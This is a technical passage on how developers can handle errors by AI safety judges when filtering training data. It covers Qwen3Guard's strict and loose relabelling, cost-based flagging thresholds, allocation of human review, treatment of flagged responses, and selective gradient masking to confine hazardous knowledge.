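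This method has the same weakness as confident learning, because neighbouring examples share systematic errors. If the judge wrongly flags four-fifths of the answers about drug doses, for example, the labels on the correctly passed answers differ from most of their neighbours' labels, so the correct labels look like the mistakes.

### Qwen3Guard's strict and loose models

Some labels are disputed because reasonable policies disagree about the text, not because the labels are wrong. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a way to separate these from mistakes. The Qwen Team had about 1.19 million prompts and responses, many labelled by a vote among several Qwen models. They split the data into halves, A and B, and trained two models on half A with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, which made one strict and the other loose. Both models then labelled half B, and the team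 marked any item on which the two disagreed as "controversial". Two models trained on half B did the same for half A.

(The report contradicts itself about which proportion produces which model. Its experiments found that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, so the strict model should be the one with extra unsafe examples.)

The Qwen Team then split the data again, and models trained on each half corrected the labels of the other, with the larger Qwen3-32B as the teacher. This distillation step had a small effect on the 4-billion-parameter guard model:

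| Test | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | +0.47 | +1.10 |
| Responses | +0.50 | +0.76 |

These are average changes in F1 points. For prompts in strict mode, the whole gain comes from one dataset, ToxicChat, and the changes on the other six cancel out.

The "controversial" label made more difference on benchmarks with unusually permissive policies. Adding it raised the guard model's score on ToxicChat from 71.1 to 80.9 in loose mode, and on OpenAI's moderation dataset from 70.2 to 80.2. Part of the gain comes from choosing the better mode for each benchmark, but a developer with a written policy can make the same choice.

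Relabelling can't remove errors that all the models share, and models from one developer tend to make the same mistakes. Qwen models produced many of the first labels and also served as the strict and loose models and the teacher.

### Choosing the threshold from the costs

A judge that outputs a probability needs a threshold above which it flags a response. Let *p* be the probability that a response is harmful, *C*_miss the cost of a miss and *C*_alarm the cost of a false alarm. Passing the response has an expected cost of *p* × *C*_miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*_alarm. Flagging is cheaper when

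$$p > \frac{C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is ten times as harmful, the threshold is 1/11, so the developer should flag every example with more than about a 9% probability of being unsafe.

The formula needs probabilities that are accurate for the developer's own data. Suppose a judge's probabilities are accurate on a benchmark where half the responses are harmful, but only 10% of the developer's responses are. The odds of harm in the developer's data are one-ninth of those on the benchmark, so the judge's probabilities are all too high for that data. A true probability of 9% comes out as about 47%, and a developer who flagged every response the judge scored above 9% would discard a lot of safe text.

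If a judge's probabilities are poor, the developer can measure *m* and *f* at several settings and add up the weighted errors at each. The table does this for the running example, with two invented stricter settings and a weight of one for each false alarm.

| Setting | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 11%, *f* = 5% | 110 | 450 | 560 | 1,550 |
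| *m* = 6%, *f* = 9% | 60 | 810 | 870 | 1,410 |
| *m* = 4%, *f* = 14% | 40 | 1,260 | 1,300 | 1,660 |

If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the middle setting is best. The strictest setting avoids 20 more misses but causes 450 more false alarms.

#### Why one ratio does not fit everything

The harm from a judge's errors depends on the topic. Failing to catch an insult does little damage compared with failing to catch instructions for a nerve agent. If missing those instructions were a thousand times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold would be 0.1%. The harm from false alarms also varies. Suleymanov and colleagues give the example of a healthcare startup whose policy allows general explanations of wellness but not diagnostic prescriptions. Losing the wellness answers would damage the startup's product, while the developer of a coding assistant might not notice their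 loss.

Each false alarm can also do more harm as false alarms accumulate. Deleting ten of 500 safe answers about drug doses matters little, but deleting ten of the last 40 could leave the model with almost nothing but refusals to learn from.

The best threshold also depends on where the judge is used in training. A false alarm on a prompt can teach the model to refuse harmless requests. If that is five times as bad as deleting a harmless response, and a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold rises from 9% to 33%. A miss on a prompt may also be less harmful than a miss on a response, since a later check can still catch the harmful answer.

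In reinforcement learning, a fixed threshold discards information, and the experiments with Jev suggest using the probability itself as the reward. The developer still has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against a given probability of harm.

### Spending 500 human reviews

Suppose the developer can afford to have people read 500 of the 10,000 responses. The obvious choice is the ones the judge was unsure about. In this version of the running example, the judge's confidence divides the responses as follows:

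| Group | Responses | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident passes | 7,700 | 60 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 1,400 | 50 | 330 |
| Confident flags | 900 | 0 | 120 |

More than a quarter of the uncertain verdicts are wrong, so reviewing them corrects many errors. But even if people reviewed all 1,400, the 60 harmful examples that the judge confidently labeled safe would stay in the training data, and contamination would fall only from 1.27% to 0.67%. These remaining errors are also the most likely to be systematic, because they are the ones the judge makes with the most confidence.

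Reading confident passes at random is slow, because only one in 128 is a miss. A second judge can narrow the search. Suppose it flags 5% of the safe responses among the confident passes and half of the 60 misses, since judges often miss the same harm. It would object to 412 responses, 30 of them harmful. The 500 reviews could then go as follows:

| Group | Reviews | Expected misses found | Expected false alarms found | Cost saved per review |
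|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident passes, second judge objects | 150 | 11 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Confident passes, both judges agree | 100 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Uncertain | 150 | 5 | 35 | 0.59 |
| Confident flags | 100 | 0 | 13 | 0.13 |

The last column counts a false alarm as one unit and a miss as ten. By that measure, the developer should read all the disputed passes first and spend the rest on uncertain cases. But the other two groups need some reviews because otherwise nobody would know how many errors they contain. (The audit of Jev's confident misses suggests that the second judge may find far fewer than half.)

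If people review 100 of the agreed passes and find no harm, up to about 3% of all agreed passes, or around 220 responses, could still be harmful. A developer who needs a tighter limit has to move reviews to this group from the others. If the developer samples at random within each group, the same 500 labels can also be used to audit *m* and *f*.

This plan corrects only about 65 of the judge's 560 errors. Spending all 500 reviews on uncertain cases would correct about 136, including slightly more misses, but the developer would learn nothing about the confident misses. The reviews are more useful for finding patterns in the errors than for correcting individual ones. If eight of the 11 confident misses are stories, the developer can search the other passes for harmful stories or stop trusting the judge on fiction.

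The same applies to false alarms. Suppose 400 of the 450 false alarms are about drug doses, and the judge also correctly flagged 89 harmful responses on that topic. People could then read all 489 flagged dose responses within the next 500 reviews. That would keep 89% of the safe responses that the filter would otherwise remove.

### Dropping, rewriting or down-weighting a flagged response

After review, most flagged responses will still have only the judge's verdict. The developer has several options for them, and the effect depends on whether the flag was right:

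| Treatment | 890 correct flags | 450 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | Removes the harm | Loses the safe answers |
| Rewrite as a refusal | Removes the harm | Teaches refusal of harmless questions |
| Rewrite as a careful answer | Removes the harmful details | Keeps an answer, perhaps a vaguer one |
| Keep at one-tenth weight | Counts as 89 harmful responses | Counts as 45 safe responses |

Dropping data is simple and can work well when there is plenty of other data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training models from scratch. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random-guessing baseline, and the models kept their beneficial abilities.

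Rewriting a flagged response keeps its topic in the data. But turning the response into a refusal, as *GR-SAP* does, is risky when the flag is wrong and can be a mistake even when the flag is right. If the nurse's question about morphine got a truly harmful answer, the answer needs to change, but the question is still harmless. Rewriting the response as a direct answer would suit both cases, but it takes more work, and the new answer needs its own check.

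Lower weights seem like a natural compromise, but the arithmetic is against them. Keeping all the flagged responses at one-tenth weight would raise contamination from 1.27% to 2.3%, because two-thirds of them are harmful. More generally, if a response has weight *w*, its expected cost is

$$w\,p\,C_{\text{miss}} + (1-w)(1-p)\,C_{\text{alarm}}$$

This is linear in *w*, so the best weight is always 0 or 1, and the earlier threshold determines which. A weight in between makes sense only when the harm from errors is not proportional to the weight, as when a topic has so few answers left that even a weak example helps. Loss corrections instead use weights to cancel the average effect of the judge's errors.

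### Confining the harm that a filter misses

No threshold catches every harmful document without also discarding too much harmless text. One classifier for hazardous biology found 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of its flags were correct, and using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) cite that example in *Beyond Data Filtering* and test an alternative called selective gradient masking, developed with Anthropic in December 2025. It tries to confine what the model learns from harmful text to a few parameters and then delete them, so not all harmful text has to be kept out of the training data.

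Before training, the developer reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as the unwanted subject can update only the reserved parameters, because the method sets all the other gradients to zero.
- Text that is confidently labelled as ordinary passes through the network with the reserved parameters switched off, so the model learns to work without them.
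- All other text, including any harm that the judge missed, trains the whole network normally.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The method can also remove knowledge learned from unlabelled text on the subject, because the reserved parameters already specialise in that subject. Shilov and colleagues found that this text mostly updated those parameters, even with no masking.

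They first tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject, and left some of the Spanish unlabelled. With 20% of it unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After deletion, it performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage, which is the second number divided by the first, was under 0.7%. It stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. An ordinary filter has a leakage of 100%, since the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

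For a more realistic test, the researchers removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, where articles on other subjects also contain some biology. At the same level of general knowledge, the masked model knew less biology than models trained on filtered data, even when the filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method needed about 5–6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

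The removal was as durable as filtering. When the researchers retrained the models on biology, the masked model and the strictly filtered model each took 350 steps to recover the knowledge, while a model treated with a standard method for erasing knowledge after training took 50. Another study, *DETER*, suggests that filtering itself is not very durable, because its largest filtered model recovered its performance on medical text after training on only 100,000 tokens of it.

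These results are promising but indirect evidence for safety judges. In the Spanish test, the unlabelled text resembled the labelled text. If a judge catches plain harmful instructions but misses harm in stories, the missed harm may resemble the labelled harm much less, and more of it could leak into the parameters that the developer keeps. The method also doesn't recover safe text wrongly labelled as harmful, because that text updates only the parameters that the developer later deletes. The tests removed a subject that the model had learned in pretraining, whereas much of the harm in fine-tuning data is a habit of complying with harmful requests. All the results measure how well the models predict text, not whether they can help with a dangerous task.

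Researchers have since extended the idea. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, put different kinds of dangerous knowledge in separate modules that a developer can switch on for trusted users. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the masking to models made of many specialised sub-networks, and moves hazardous knowledge into a few that the developer can remove. Anthropic has not used the modular method in any Claude model or tested it at the scale of its largest models. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate the two.
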